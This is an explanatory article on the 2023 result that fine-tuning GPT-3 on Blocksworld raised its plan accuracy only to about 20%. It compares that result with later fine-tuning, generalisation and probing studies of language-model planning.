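# The 2023 finding that fine-tuning GPT-3 on Blocksworld barely improved its planning

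## What the 2023 experiment tested and found

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. For decades the field has relied on planners, which are programs that take a formal description of the available actions and search for a sequence that works. Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 instead learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. By 2022 researchers were asking whether this training had also given the models some ability to plan.

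In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan, Kambhampati and colleagues found that language models mostly could not plan. Most of the paper concerns models without extra training, but one paragraph describes fine-tuning GPT-3 on 1,000 problems from Blocksworld, a block-stacking task, with their solutions. The fine-tuned model solved 122 of 600 new problems, about 20%, and the researchers concluded that such training has "a limited impact". Sceptics have since cited the result against the argument that a model that cannot plan need only be trained on planning.

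People take that 20% as evidence for three different claims: that training does not raise the score, that whatever the model gained did not carry over to other kinds of problem, and that even a high score would not amount to planning. The experiment measured a score on one kind of problem, so it bears directly on the first claim and only loosely, if at all, on the other two.

### Blocksworld, by example

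Blocksworld is one of the oldest and simplest planning domains, which are types of problem with their own objects and actions. Coloured blocks stand on a table, singly or in stacks, and the task is to rearrange them by moving one block at a time with one hand. Each of the four actions has preconditions, which must be true before the action is possible, and effects, which are true afterwards. A block is "clear" when nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it.

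| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y and clear; Y is no longer clear; the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear |

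Here is a problem from the paper's appendix. Red sits on blue, and yellow sits on orange. The goal is to have orange on red, and it does not matter where the other two blocks end up. Four actions are enough:

1. Unstack yellow from orange. Yellow is clear and the hand is empty, so this is allowed, and it leaves orange clear.
2. Put down yellow, which frees the hand.
3. Pick up orange, which is now clear and on the table.
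4. Stack orange on red. Red has been clear all along.

A plan is a sequence of actions, like this one, that can be carried out from the starting state and ends in a state that meets the goal. It need not be the shortest. When the group gave this problem to GPT-4 in English, its plan also took red off blue and set it on the table before moving orange. Those two actions were unnecessary, but the six-step plan still reached the goal, so it counted as correct.

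GPT-4 failed on the same problem when the prompt used PDDL, the formal language that planners take as input, with letters in place of colours. With the letters changed back to colours, its plan was to unstack red from blue, put down red, pick up orange, and stack orange on red. The third step is impossible because yellow is still on orange.

The group used VAL, a standard plan validator, to catch such errors. VAL starts from the initial state and goes through the actions in order, checking each action's preconditions against the current state. If they hold, it updates the state with the action's effects. In the faulty plan, the first two actions pass. The third fails because the orange block is not clear, so VAL rejects the whole plan, even though the last line, read alone, names the right final move. A plan also fails if it runs to the end without reaching the goal. VAL accepts any plan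 that works, because it does not compare the answer with a reference solution.

The rest of the procedure was also automatic. A generator from the International Planning Competition produced the problems. Templates translated them into English, and other templates translated the model's answers back into formal actions for VAL. In the later version of the paper, an answer counted as wrong if the software could not extract a plan from it.

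The problems were small, with three to five blocks and, in most cases, a shortest plan of eight actions or fewer. Five distinct blocks can be arranged on a table in only 501 ways, and four blocks in 73. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, took 0.149 seconds on average to find a shortest plan.

### The fine-tuning run

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on examples of one task. Each example pairs a problem with its correct answer, and training adjusts the model's weights to make that answer slightly more probable. Researchers hope that after many such adjustments, the model will also answer new problems correctly. An example placed in the prompt can also inform the model's answer, but it doesn't change the weights.

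The group fine-tuned OpenAI's original GPT-3 model, davinci, on a dataset of 1,000 items, each consisting of an initial state, a goal and a plan. They trained the model on about 800 of the items and used the other 200 or so as a validation set to monitor the training. They kept OpenAI's default training settings. The test problems were separate from all 1,000 items.

Valmeekam and colleagues published two sets of results. They first reported the experiment in an appendix in February 2023, with two tasks and 500 test problems. In the first task, any valid plan counted as correct, and the fine-tuned model solved 82 of 500, or 16.4%. In the second, each action took one minute and the model had to find a plan with the lowest total time, which here means the fewest actions. It solved 110 of 500, or 22%. The rewritten paper of May 2023, later published at the NeurIPS conference, includes only the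 first task, with 600 test problems. The fine-tuned model solved 122 of them, or 20.3%.

If the 600 problems are a random sample from the generator, the standard error of the 20.3% score is the square root of 0.203 × 0.797 / 600, or about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 24%. The February score of 16.4% has an interval of about 13% to 20%, so the two versions' results are consistent. The larger test set may also have been slightly easier, since untuned models scored a little higher on it too.

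In the February scores, the fine-tuned model was oddly better at finding optimal plans than valid ones. Every optimal plan is also valid, so finding one can't be easier. The gap of 5.6 points is a little over two standard errors if the scores are treated as independent, so chance is a possible but weak explanation. The group may have trained separately for the two tasks, or the different prompt wording may have helped, but they don't discuss the gap.

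Two of the three fine-tuning counts also appear elsewhere in the group's tables as scores for untuned GPT-3. In February, the group reported 122 of 600 as its score on an easier exercise, in which the prompt shows a problem and its plan, then poses the same problem again with the goal spelled out in full. An early draft of *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023), the group's benchmark paper, gives untuned GPT-3 a score of 110 of 500 on that exercise, the same as the fine-tuned count for optimal plans. Both matches may be coincidence, and nothing in the papers shows an error. But a copying error would produce the same matches, so 82 of 500 is the safer figure to use if only one is needed. It supports much the same reading, though it is below a fifth and the other two scores are above it.

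### Low level, large rise

Whether 20% is a poor result depends on what it is compared with, so the table below lists it beside the two papers' other Blocksworld results. The untuned models received the rules in English and one solved example before each problem. A dash means neither version gives a score.

| Who or what | Any valid plan | Cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, untuned | 6/600 (1%) | 2/600 (0.3%) |
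| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT), untuned | 37/600 (6.2%) | — |
| Instruct-GPT3, untuned | 41/600 (6.8%) | 35/600 (5.8%) |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned (February) | 82/500 (16.4%) | 110/500 (22%) |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned (May) | 122/600 (20.3%) | — |
| GPT-4, untuned | 206/600 (34.3%) | — |
| People | 39/50 (78%) | 35/50 (70%) |

The same base model went from 6 correct plans in 600 to 122, about a twentyfold increase. The February scores are better compared with those in the early benchmark draft, which also used 500 problems. In that draft, Valmeekam and colleagues recorded 3 correct plans for untuned GPT-3, and 1 when the plan had to be optimal, so the February scores of 82 and 110 are even larger proportional increases. After fine-tuning on about 800 examples, a plain text predictor outscored ChatGPT and Instruct-GPT3 (a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions), and only GPT-4 scored higher.

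"Barely improves" is therefore wrong about how much the score changed, though it is fair enough as a description of the model's final performance. Four out of five plans still failed, on problems that a planner solves in a fraction of a second. In February, Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledged "an uptick" but stressed that performance remained around 20%. Shortening this result to "fine-tuning barely helps" confuses the final score with the change, and a reader could easily suppose that the score had hardly moved.

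The twentyfold figure also calls for caution, because the baseline was close to zero and the absolute gain was 19 percentage points. The baseline may also have depended on the prompt. When the group took problems that Instruct-GPT3 had solved and changed the example in the prompt, the model's accuracy fell sharply, so one prompt is an unreliable measure of what an untuned model can do. Some of the improvement may have come from learning the answer format rather than choosing better actions. An untuned model can lose points by departing from the expected format, and fine-tuning on 800 examples in a fixed format would correct that. Nobody published a breakdown of the fine-tuned model's errors by type, which would help to separate these effects.

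The human success rate of 78% is uncertain because it comes from only 50 people. They were recruited online, and each attempted one problem, picked at random from the test set, after reading the same rules and working through an example. Thirty-nine produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were also the shortest possible, although the task didn't require that. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 65% to 87%. Even the low end is so far above the fine-tuned model's 20% that sampling error can't explain the gap. The participants could also draw, since their instructions recommended pen and paper, whereas the fine-tuned model, as far as the description goes, had learned to go straight from the problem to the plan.

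### What the group did not report

The sampling interval accounts only for the choice of test problems, not for variation between training runs, and Valmeekam and colleagues describe a single run. They set the model's temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from its answers but does not show how much a second round of fine-tuning would have differed from the first.

The paper reports no other training settings, so it does not compare 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, longer training, or a second base model. This omission matters because later groups scored much higher on problems of this size with other set-ups. With only one setting reported, the result cannot show whether performance had levelled off.

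The published results also omit the model's score on the 800 training problems, which makes the 20% hard to interpret. The model may have solved nearly all of them, which would mean it memorised them without learning the task, or only a fifth, which would mean it had too little training or the wrong kind. The published figures fit either failure, and the two call for opposite remedies.

The group also did not publish the fine-tuned model's scores by number of blocks. It did so for untuned GPT-3 and Instruct-GPT3, and neither solved any five-block problems. The fine-tuned model's 20% average could mean that it solved the smallest problems and failed all the rest, or that it solved about a fifth at every size.

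The make-up of the training set is just as unclear. The group call the 1,000 problems distinct and separate from the test set, but they do not say how many blocks those problems had or how long their plans were. Some test problems could also be training problems with the colours swapped, which is quite possible with so few blocks, and the group do not say whether they ruled this out. Presumably the same generator made both sets. If so, this was an in-distribution test, with new problems of the same kind and size as the training problems.

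Neither version of the paper, in the main text or the appendices, tests the fine-tuned model out of distribution, that is, on problems that differ from the training problems, for example in number of blocks, wording or domain. The group had two suitable sets of problems but ran them only on untuned models. Their February test suite included an exercise on larger Blocksworld problems, whose printed example uses seven and eight blocks. The May version added Logistics, a domain in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, where GPT-4 solved 28 of 200 problems when given one example.

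The same goes for their best-known test of this sort, Mystery Blocksworld. It keeps the logic of Blocksworld but changes the names. In the misleading version, picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast", and a block that sits on another "craves" it. A second version uses random strings of letters and digits. The prompt still sets out every precondition and effect under the new names, so a planner faces essentially the same problem. The idea goes back to Drew McDermott, who put a disguised domain into the 1998 planning competition to check that the entrants did not rely on knowing the domain in advance.

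Untuned GPT-4 did very badly when the familiar names in Blocksworld were replaced. With no example in the prompt, it solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems, 1 of 600 with misleading names and none with random ones. Adding one solved example helped a little, raising its score with misleading names to 26 of 600. An example that tracked the state of the blocks after every action raised it to 54, compared with 214 on ordinary Blocksworld with the same kind of prompt. GPT-4's score on ordinary Blocksworld evidently depended heavily on familiar words. Untuned GPT-3 produced 6 correct plans on ordinary Blocksworld, none with misleading names and 1 with random ones.

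The group published no test of whether the fine-tuned GPT-3 would collapse in the same way. Perhaps it would have, but the model that did collapse was a different one, trained in a different way. The common summary that GPT-3's gains "did not generalise" therefore needs evidence from other experiments.

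## Later training experiments on problems of the same size

The claim that training does not raise the score is the easiest of the three to check, because other groups have trained language models on small Blocksworld problems and tested them on new ones of the same size. In four such experiments, the best models solved at least 90% of the test problems, so the claim is wrong as a general statement about language models. The remaining questions are why GPT-3 did so much worse and how much a 90% score shows when so few small problems exist.

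Valmeekam and colleagues had not ruled out such results. In the February 2023 version of their paper, they wrote that they saw no reason in advance why a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, could not complete plans accurately if trained only on sequences of actions and states.

### The four experiments

One of the four, *Plansformer* (Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues, December 2022), predates the GPT-3 result. It tested a fine-tuned version of CodeT5, a model hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3 that had learned from computer code. The researchers generated 18,000 problems with two to five blocks and used Fast Downward to find a plan for each. They trained the model on 14,400 problems and tested it on the other 3,600. Over five random splits of the data, an average of 90.04% of its plans were valid. Before fine-tuning, CodeT5's rate was 0.6%, about the same as GPT-3's.

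Pallagani and colleagues also tried the trained model on an earlier set of problems from the Arizona State group, whose blocks had different names ("a" instead of "b1", for instance). It solved 66% of them. The new names may explain much of the drop, though the two sets of problems may have differed in other ways.

Bohnet, Nova and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) used a larger range of sizes in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*. They generated 28,000 different problems with three to seven blocks and trained a small Gemini model on shortest plans for 25,500 of them. The model scored 96.26% on new problems from the same range.

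*Unlocking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models with Maximum Diversity Fine-tuning* (Li, Chen and Varakantham, 2024) offers the closest comparison with the GPT-3 experiment. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and Meta's much smaller Llama-3-8b on 1,000 four-block problems, about as many as GPT-3 had. On 500 new four-block problems, the share solved rose from 3.6% to 91.9% for GPT-3.5-turbo and from zero to 91.3% for Llama-3-8b. On the Arizona State group's test set, which also contains problems with three and five blocks, the trained models (evidently the 1,000-example versions) solved 90.6% and 84.3% respectively. Human participants in the 2023 study had solved 78%.

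Fine-tuning on just 100 examples brought GPT-3.5-turbo to 61.8% on four-block problems and Llama-3-8b to 43.9%. With 4,000, they scored 96.5% and 99.3%. Li and colleagues also report that GPT-3.5-turbo scored 72.4% with 200 examples and 81.9% with 400, but it is unclear which problems those scores are for. They describe the test set as a mixture of problems with three to six blocks, yet its scores for 100 and 1,000 examples are identical to the four-block scores. Either way, each further gain took many more examples than the last. Llama-3-8b needed about 20,000 randomly chosen examples to reach 99% on five-block problems, or about 7,500 when Li and colleagues chose the examples for variety.

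Most of the correct plans were also optimal, meaning as short as possible. After 100 examples, 89.3% of GPT-3.5-turbo's correct plans were optimal, almost the same share as among the human participants' correct plans.

The most recent experiment produced the highest scores. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, trained Google's Gemma-2-9b on 21,851 plans made by Fast Downward for problems with three to five blocks. Across three training runs, the model solved an average of about 100% of 166 held-out problems. That is too few problems to tell a perfect model from one that fails 1 or 2% of the time, but more than enough to rule out a success rate near 20%.

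Emami and colleagues got nearly the same result without a planner to make the training plans. They started from a random arrangement, made two to five random legal moves, and used the final arrangement as the goal. A model trained on these random walks reached the goal in 97% of its tests. Problems made this way never need more than five actions, so they are easier than many in the Arizona State set.

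### Why GPT-3 may have stopped near 20%

Valmeekam and colleagues explained the low score by citing other researchers' finding that language models trained on reasoning problems tend to learn statistical features of the examples and miss the underlying causal structure. That may well be true, but it can't account for the score by itself, because GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3-8b are also language models and they solved more than 80% of the same group's problems. Either they avoided this weakness or a model can solve most small problems despite it.

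Li's results are strong evidence that a lack of training data doesn't explain GPT-3's poor performance. GPT-3.5-turbo did three times as well after training on 100 examples as GPT-3 did after about 800. GPT-3's examples also covered several problem sizes, while Li's all had four blocks, but that difference probably doesn't explain GPT-3's result either. When Li and colleagues used 1,000 five-block examples instead, GPT-3.5-turbo still solved 84.8% of new five-block problems.

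The choice of examples could have mattered more than their number. Li and colleagues deliberately made some training sets with plenty of examples of some kinds of problem and very few of others, and Llama-3-8b did worse when trained on these sets. GPT-3's training set may also have been unbalanced.

The difference in base models is a more promising explanation. The original GPT-3 was a plain text predictor from 2020, whereas CodeT5 had been trained on code in eight programming languages and Gemma-2 on large amounts of code and mathematics. Both Pallagani and Emami think training on code helps because a plan resembles a short program. Size seems to matter less, since CodeT5 did well despite being small. A model's score before fine-tuning is also a poor guide to its score afterwards, because Llama-3-8b started at zero.

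With the same 1,000 training examples, Li's group got 74.6% from the older Llama-2-7b, 86.3% from Llama-3-8b and 91.9% from GPT-3.5-turbo. These differences between base models are substantial, but much smaller than GPT-3's shortfall of about 70 points. On their own data, Emami and colleagues tried Llama 3 and a small transformer trained from scratch, and report, without giving scores, that neither came near a reasonable level. Yet Li's group got Llama-3-8b above 90%. The same family of model can apparently succeed in one set-up and fail in another, so the base model probably doesn't fully explain GPT-3's shortfall either.

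Training settings might explain the rest, since the Arizona State group tried only OpenAI's defaults. The number of epochs, or passes through the training examples, can matter. Li and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-turbo for far fewer epochs than the Llama models because OpenAI's service was expensive (about $1,200 for 10,000 examples). They say this is why Llama-3-8b overtook GPT-3.5-turbo at 4,000 examples. GPT-3 might also have improved with more epochs.

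The English wording of the problems is unlikely to explain GPT-3's small improvement, because Li's group built on the Arizona State code and described the problems in the same sentences. A mismatch between the training and test prompts is harder to rule out. Li's group found that trained models did better when the prompt left out the solved example that untrained models need. The 2023 papers don't show what the training prompts looked like, so GPT-3 may have been tested on prompts laid out differently from those it was trained on.

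Format errors may also have caused much of GPT-3's poor performance, but when Li and colleagues examined the untrained models' failures in their experiment, they found wrong plans, not correct plans in the wrong format. GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3-8b therefore improved mainly by choosing better actions.

The remaining possible explanation is bad luck in a single run. In Li's experiments, the standard deviation between runs was at most about 2 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and usually a few points for the Llama models. But training can be much less stable. Emami and colleagues trained one version of Gemma on random walks with the full state of the blocks written out after each action. Its average score was 75%, with a standard deviation of 26 points over three runs. An unlucky run could therefore have lowered GPT-3's score considerably, but it could hardly account for the entire gap.

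Nobody appears to have published a rerun on the original GPT-3, and none of the later experiments changes only one factor. Li's experiment comes closest. It used a similar number of examples, similar English and the same test problems, but a different model and different training settings. Those two changes are the most likely causes of the different result, and the evidence can't separate their effects.

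### How few small problems there are

All these scores come from tests on unseen problems, but with so few blocks, an unseen problem can be very similar to one the model was trained on. None of the four papers gives the number of possible problems at each size, though it is not difficult to calculate.

With the hand empty, four blocks have 73 possible arrangements. A problem pairs a starting arrangement with a different goal, so there are 73 × 72 = 5,256 combinations. Many of these differ only in their colours. Moving red from blue to yellow is the same task as moving orange from yellow to blue, provided the other blocks also correspond. Four colours can be reassigned in 24 ways, so most problems belong to a family of 24, and dividing 5,256 by 24 gives 219. A few symmetrical problems belong to smaller families. For example, if the only stack at the start is red on blue and the goal is to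 have every block on the table, swapping the other two blocks changes nothing. Counting these smaller families correctly brings the total to 223 distinct problems.

| Blocks | Arrangements | Start–goal pairs | Distinct problems after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 156 | 26 |
| 4 | 73 | 5,256 | 223 |
| 5 | 501 | 250,500 | 2,104 |
| 6 | 4,051 | 16,406,550 | 22,949 |

These figures assume that each goal specifies a complete arrangement. The English prompts often list only which block should be on which, but each list matches exactly one arrangement, the one with every other block on the table, so the number of possible goals is the same.

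Li's datasets came close to these limits, with 5,000 of the 5,256 possible four-block problems and 128 of the 156 possible three-block problems. There were too few three-block problems for the group to train on 1,000 of them. A training set of 4,000 four-block examples would have held about three-quarters of all possible four-block problems, which makes Llama-3-8b's 99.3% much less impressive.

A training set of 1,000 examples contains only about a fifth of the four-block problems exactly as written, but it contains nearly all of the 223 distinct ones in some colouring. If the training problems are an even sample, about 99% of the test problems have at least one twin among them, meaning a problem that is identical once the blocks are renamed. A model could then score very highly by recognising the twin and copying its plan with the colours changed. Working out which block corresponds to which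 takes some skill, but it doesn't require finding a plan for a new situation.

All four papers keep the test problems separate from the training problems, but none mentions removing renamed versions of training problems. Li and colleagues don't say whether they checked the Arizona State test set for problems that were in their training data. If they didn't, roughly a fifth of its four-block problems could be exact repeats. This would change the result only slightly, because even if a fifth of the whole set were repeats and GPT-3.5-turbo got every one of them right, it would still have solved about 88% of the rest.

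Twins are a more serious concern, and they affect Plansformer as well. It was trained on 14,400 problems, but there are fewer than 2,400 distinct problems of the sizes it covered. Emami's model had over 21,000 training examples for about the same number of distinct problems. Nearly every test problem for both models probably had a twin in the training data, so these two scores cannot show whether the models did more than match each problem to its twin and rename the blocks.

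Li's results can, because the group also trained and tested on five and six blocks. Each added block multiplies the number of distinct problems by about ten while the training set stays at 1,000 problems, so twins become rare. The second column below is an estimate that assumes every problem was equally likely to be drawn. The scores are Li's, for models trained and tested on the same number of blocks.

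| Blocks | Test problems with a twin in training | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama-3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 99% | 91.9% | 91.3% |
| 5 | about 38% | 84.8% | 71.6% |
| 6 | about 4% | 70.6% | 58.6% |

Scores fall as fewer test problems have twins in the training data, though six-block problems also need longer plans, which would lower the scores anyway. But scores fall far less than they would if the models could only copy. With six blocks, a model that solved every problem with a twin and no others would score about 4%, and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 70.6%. It also did better than copying would allow on four-block problems with only 100 training examples. About 36% of those test problems would have had a twin, and it scored 61.8%.

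The models may still have used looser kinds of matching. A six-block problem can contain smaller rearrangements that appeared many times in training, and a model may be able to combine these into a plan. Putting every block on the table and then building the goal stacks from the bottom up also solves any Blocksworld problem. The high share of shortest plans suggests that the models weren't relying on this method alone, since it often moves blocks that could have stayed where they were.

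## Tests on larger problems and unfamiliar domains

The high scores in these four experiments came from tests on problems of the same sizes as in training. Researchers have since changed the number of blocks, the names and format of the problems, and the domain between training and testing. Trained models kept part of their gains on problems with one or two extra blocks but solved almost nothing in domains they had not trained on.

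### More blocks

Li and colleagues trained each model on 1,000 problems of a single size and also tested it on the other sizes. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model and training | 3 blocks | 4 blocks | 5 blocks | 6 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, untuned | 8.0 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, four blocks | 98.0 | 91.9 | 65.8 | 34.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, five blocks | 81.0 | 88.0 | 84.8 | 68.0 |
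| GPT-3.5-turbo, six blocks | 74.0 | 75.4 | 77.0 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3-8b, four blocks | 85.0 | 91.3 | 46.4 | 15.0 |
| Llama-3-8b, five blocks | 73.0 | 82.3 | 71.6 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3-8b, six blocks | 63.0 | 65.6 | 69.2 | 58.6 |

After training on four-block problems, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 91.9% at that size, 65.8% at five blocks and 34.0% at six. The untuned model solved only 2 of the 500 six-block problems, so nearly all of the 34.0% came from training on smaller problems. The model can't have simply copied training solutions, because no six-block problem exactly matches a four-block one, although some leave two blocks untouched and so amount to four-block problems. More four-block examples also raised the six-block score, which was only 15.4% after 100 examples.

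GPT-3.5-turbo did much better at six blocks after training on five, solving 68.0% of the problems. The version trained on six blocks solved 70.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The extra block even had a colour that was missing from the five-block training problems. Llama-3-8b had a larger gap in the same test, solving 39.2% after training on five blocks and 58.6% after training on six.

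The GPT-3.5-turbo model trained on six-block problems solved 74% of three-block problems, hardly more than it solved at six blocks, while the model trained on four-block problems solved 98%. A model with a general method should make fewer errors on easier problems, so what the six-block model learned was at least partly tied to problem size.

Emami and colleagues tested a larger jump, giving their Gemma models, trained on three to five blocks, 261 PlanBench problems with six to ten blocks. They had tried three types of training data: planner-made plans, random walks, and random walks that never return to an earlier arrangement. The figures below are mean percentages over three training runs, with standard deviations.

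| Training plans | Result | 6 blocks | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner-made | Goal reached | 59 ± 27 | 31 ± 17 | 14 ± 14 | 6 ± 5 | 6 ± 6 |
| Planner-made | No illegal action | 64 ± 26 | 40 ± 20 | 23 ± 20 | 16 ± 8 | 10 ± 8 |
| Non-repeating walks | Goal reached | 53 ± 5 | 28 ± 4 | 6 ± 6 | 2 ± 3 | 0 |
| Non-repeating walks | No illegal action | 53 ± 4 | 30 ± 2 | 14 ± 6 | 16 ± 5 | 4 ± 1 |
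| Random walks | Goal reached | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | No illegal action | 72 ± 11 | 60 ± 19 | 55 ± 17 | 51 ± 21 | 58 ± 14 |

The models trained on planner-made plans were almost perfect on problems with up to five blocks, but they reached the goal in an average of 59% of six-block problems and in 6% of ten-block problems. Repeating the same training could change the six-block score by tens of percentage points.

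These models mostly failed by making an illegal move, and at ten blocks about 90% of their plans contained one. The models trained on ordinary random walks broke the rules less often but never reached a goal. Emami and colleagues suspect that ordinary random walks resembled the test problems least of all the training data. The walks' short length probably contributed too, since five moves are too few to solve most six-block problems.

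Two experiments from July 2026 show how much a different training method can help. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 3,035 Blocksworld problems whose plans had at most 16 actions. The 2,740 test problems had plans of up to 42 actions. The model solved 29.4% of them when trained only on correct plans. The researchers then had the model explore, used a validator to catch its failed attempts, and trained it to go back to an earlier step after a failure. This raised the score to 50.4%. Beresnev and colleagues credit backtracking with helping to solve only a little over 11% of the nearly 700 problems that only this version solved, so most of the improvement had another source, perhaps the additional examples. The test set also included short plans, so 50.4% overstates success on long ones.

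Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, scored above 99% on unseen Blocksworld problems with small transformers trained from scratch. They split the method of unstacking everything first into single steps and trained the model to carry out each one. At test time the model ran in a loop with an external memory and received only the part of it needed for the next step. This is good evidence that a transformer can learn to execute a planning procedure reliably. But it provides little evidence about performance on larger problems, because the training data included examples at every size tested, and the researchers supplied the procedure.

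### New names and formats

GPT-4 did far worse on Mystery Blocksworld, which showed that new names can badly hurt a model not trained on planning. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) also tested a model they had not trained on planning. As they replaced more of the names of Blocksworld's properties, the model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%.

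In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of training a model on renamed problems. They used Qwen3-1.7B and 40,000 PDDL examples, 4,000 from each of ten domains, and set aside a fifth of them for validation. With ordinary names, the trained model produced valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the same domains.

For the renaming test, the researchers replaced the names of actions, properties and objects with labels such as "a_0" and "p_3". They drew new labels for every example, so "a_0" could mean picking up a block in one problem and stacking it in the next. A model therefore had to work out what each label meant from the rules in the prompt, or recognise a familiar domain from the pattern of its rules. During training, the researchers gradually raised the share of renamed examples from none to all, and they renamed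 the test problems too.

The average fell to 71.4%, mostly because of one of the ten domains. Maintenance dropped from 98% to zero, which accounts for 9.8 of the 11.5 points lost. The average across the other nine domains fell only from 81.2% to 79.3%, and Blocksworld rose from 90% to 100%. Belcamino and colleagues interpret the overall drop as strong dependence on surface wording, but these results point to a narrower problem. Even a small model can solve Blocksworld without familiar words if its training data includes renamed problems. The researchers did not test the model trained with ordinary names on renamed problems, which would have been the closest equivalent of giving Mystery Blocksworld to the fine-tuned GPT-3.

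Their format test removed the time stamps, brackets and end marker from the plans. A line such as "00100: (move truck1 depot1 depot2) END" became "move truck1 depot1 depot2", and a program restored the missing symbols before VAL checked the plan. The average score was 72.2%, and again most of the drop came from one domain, Blocksworld, which fell from 90% to 4%. The compact format can be learned, since a model that used it scored 92% on Blocksworld after reinforcement learning. Training may have been unstable, because even in the ordinary format the Blocksworld score went from 96% to 50% and back to 90% over three passes through the data. With one run per condition and 100 test problems per domain, the experiment can't separate a real effect of formatting from a bad run.

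### New domains

Belcamino and colleagues also tested all their models on 500 problems from Rover and Briefcase, two domains absent from training. None of the models solved any. Zero out of 500 is compatible with a true success rate of at most about 0.6%.

The failed plans had correct syntax, gave actions the right kinds of objects, and rarely broke a precondition. But the model went in loops or took other actions that got it no closer to the goal. It could apparently read and follow the rules of a new domain well enough to make legal moves, but it couldn't choose the moves needed to solve the problem.

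The smaller cross-domain test by Li and colleagues gave much the same result. They trained models on 200 Blocksworld problems or 400 Logistics problems, and kept these sets small so that the models would not overfit to one domain.

| Model | Training | Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Blocksworld | 72.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Logistics | 3.1% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3-8b | Blocksworld | 54.2% | 0% |
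| Llama-3-8b | Logistics | 0.3% | 44.4% |

Untuned GPT-3.5-turbo had solved 0.7% of the Logistics problems, so training on Blocksworld gave it no measurable help there. The models could learn both domains when trained on both. With 400 examples from each, Llama-3-8b solved 79.6% of Blocksworld problems and 54.0% of Logistics problems. Its Blocksworld score was 12 points higher than after training on 400 Blocksworld problems alone, which might mean that practice in one domain can support learning in another. But the evidence for this is weak at best, because the combined set was also twice as large and GPT-3.5-turbo's Logistics score fell from 45.8% to 36.4% when its training data included both domains.

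The failures in new domains are consistent, but they come from a narrow set of experiments. Belcamino and colleagues used one model with 1.7 billion parameters and ran each kind of training once. They acknowledge that ten training domains may be too few for a model to find what different planning problems have in common. They also don't report how well the model does on Rover and Briefcase after training on them. It solved only 16% of problems in Satellite, one of its training domains, so part of the failure could be that the two new domains are too hard for a model of this size. Much larger commercial models are a separate case. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tests them on eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks.

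Some apparent successes in new domains involve a skill other than planning. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), a model is trained by reinforcement learning to translate planning problems into PDDL, which the planner Fast Downward then solves. The evaluation includes Mystery Blocksworld and, without further training, logic questions, trip planning and calendar scheduling. Success on the planning problems would show that the model can translate unfamiliar problems, but Fast Downward still finds the plans.

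### What the trained models represent

A model that solves new problems may have learned the rules of Blocksworld, or it may have learned which sequences of words tend to follow one another. Test scores alone don't always show which, so Emami and colleagues examined their models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as a model processes text. A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict a fact from a weighted sum of those numbers. Because the probe is so simple, if it succeeds, the model has already encoded the fact in an easily readable form.

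The researchers cut off each of the model's plans at a random step and added every possible next action, legal or illegal. They recorded the model's activations for each added action and trained a probe to predict from them whether the action was legal. More than 90% of the actions were illegal, so a classifier that rejected everything would be more than 90% accurate. They therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most of the legal actions and labels few illegal ones as legal. From the middle layers onwards, F1 was close to its maximum of 1.

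This is evidence that the models learned something about the rules. Their activations separated legal from illegal actions almost perfectly, even though their training plans contained only legal ones.

The models' representation of where the blocks were seemed much less complete. In the models trained on random walks, a probe detected perfectly whether the hand was empty but was poor at detecting which block was on which. The poor result is odd because unstacking red from blue is legal only if red is on blue, so a model that can recognise a legal unstacking must have some of this information. The model may encode it in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the probe may have had too few positive examples, since five blocks allow 20 statements of the form "X is on Y" and at most four can be true at once. Emami and colleagues also mention this kind of imbalance as a possible reason, and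 conclude that the models had only partly recovered the rules and state of Blocksworld.

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information when it writes a plan. To test that, researchers would have to alter the activations, for example so that they encode an illegal action as legal, and see whether the model then generated that action. Emami and colleagues did not do this, and some of their other results suggest a gap between what the models encoded and what they did. They checked how often a model gave every legal next action a higher probability than every illegal one. Models trained on random walks did so in 80% of test plans, but models trained on planner-made plans did so in only 9%. The low figure is partly due to the training data, since planner-made plans do not train a model to favour moves that are legal but useless.

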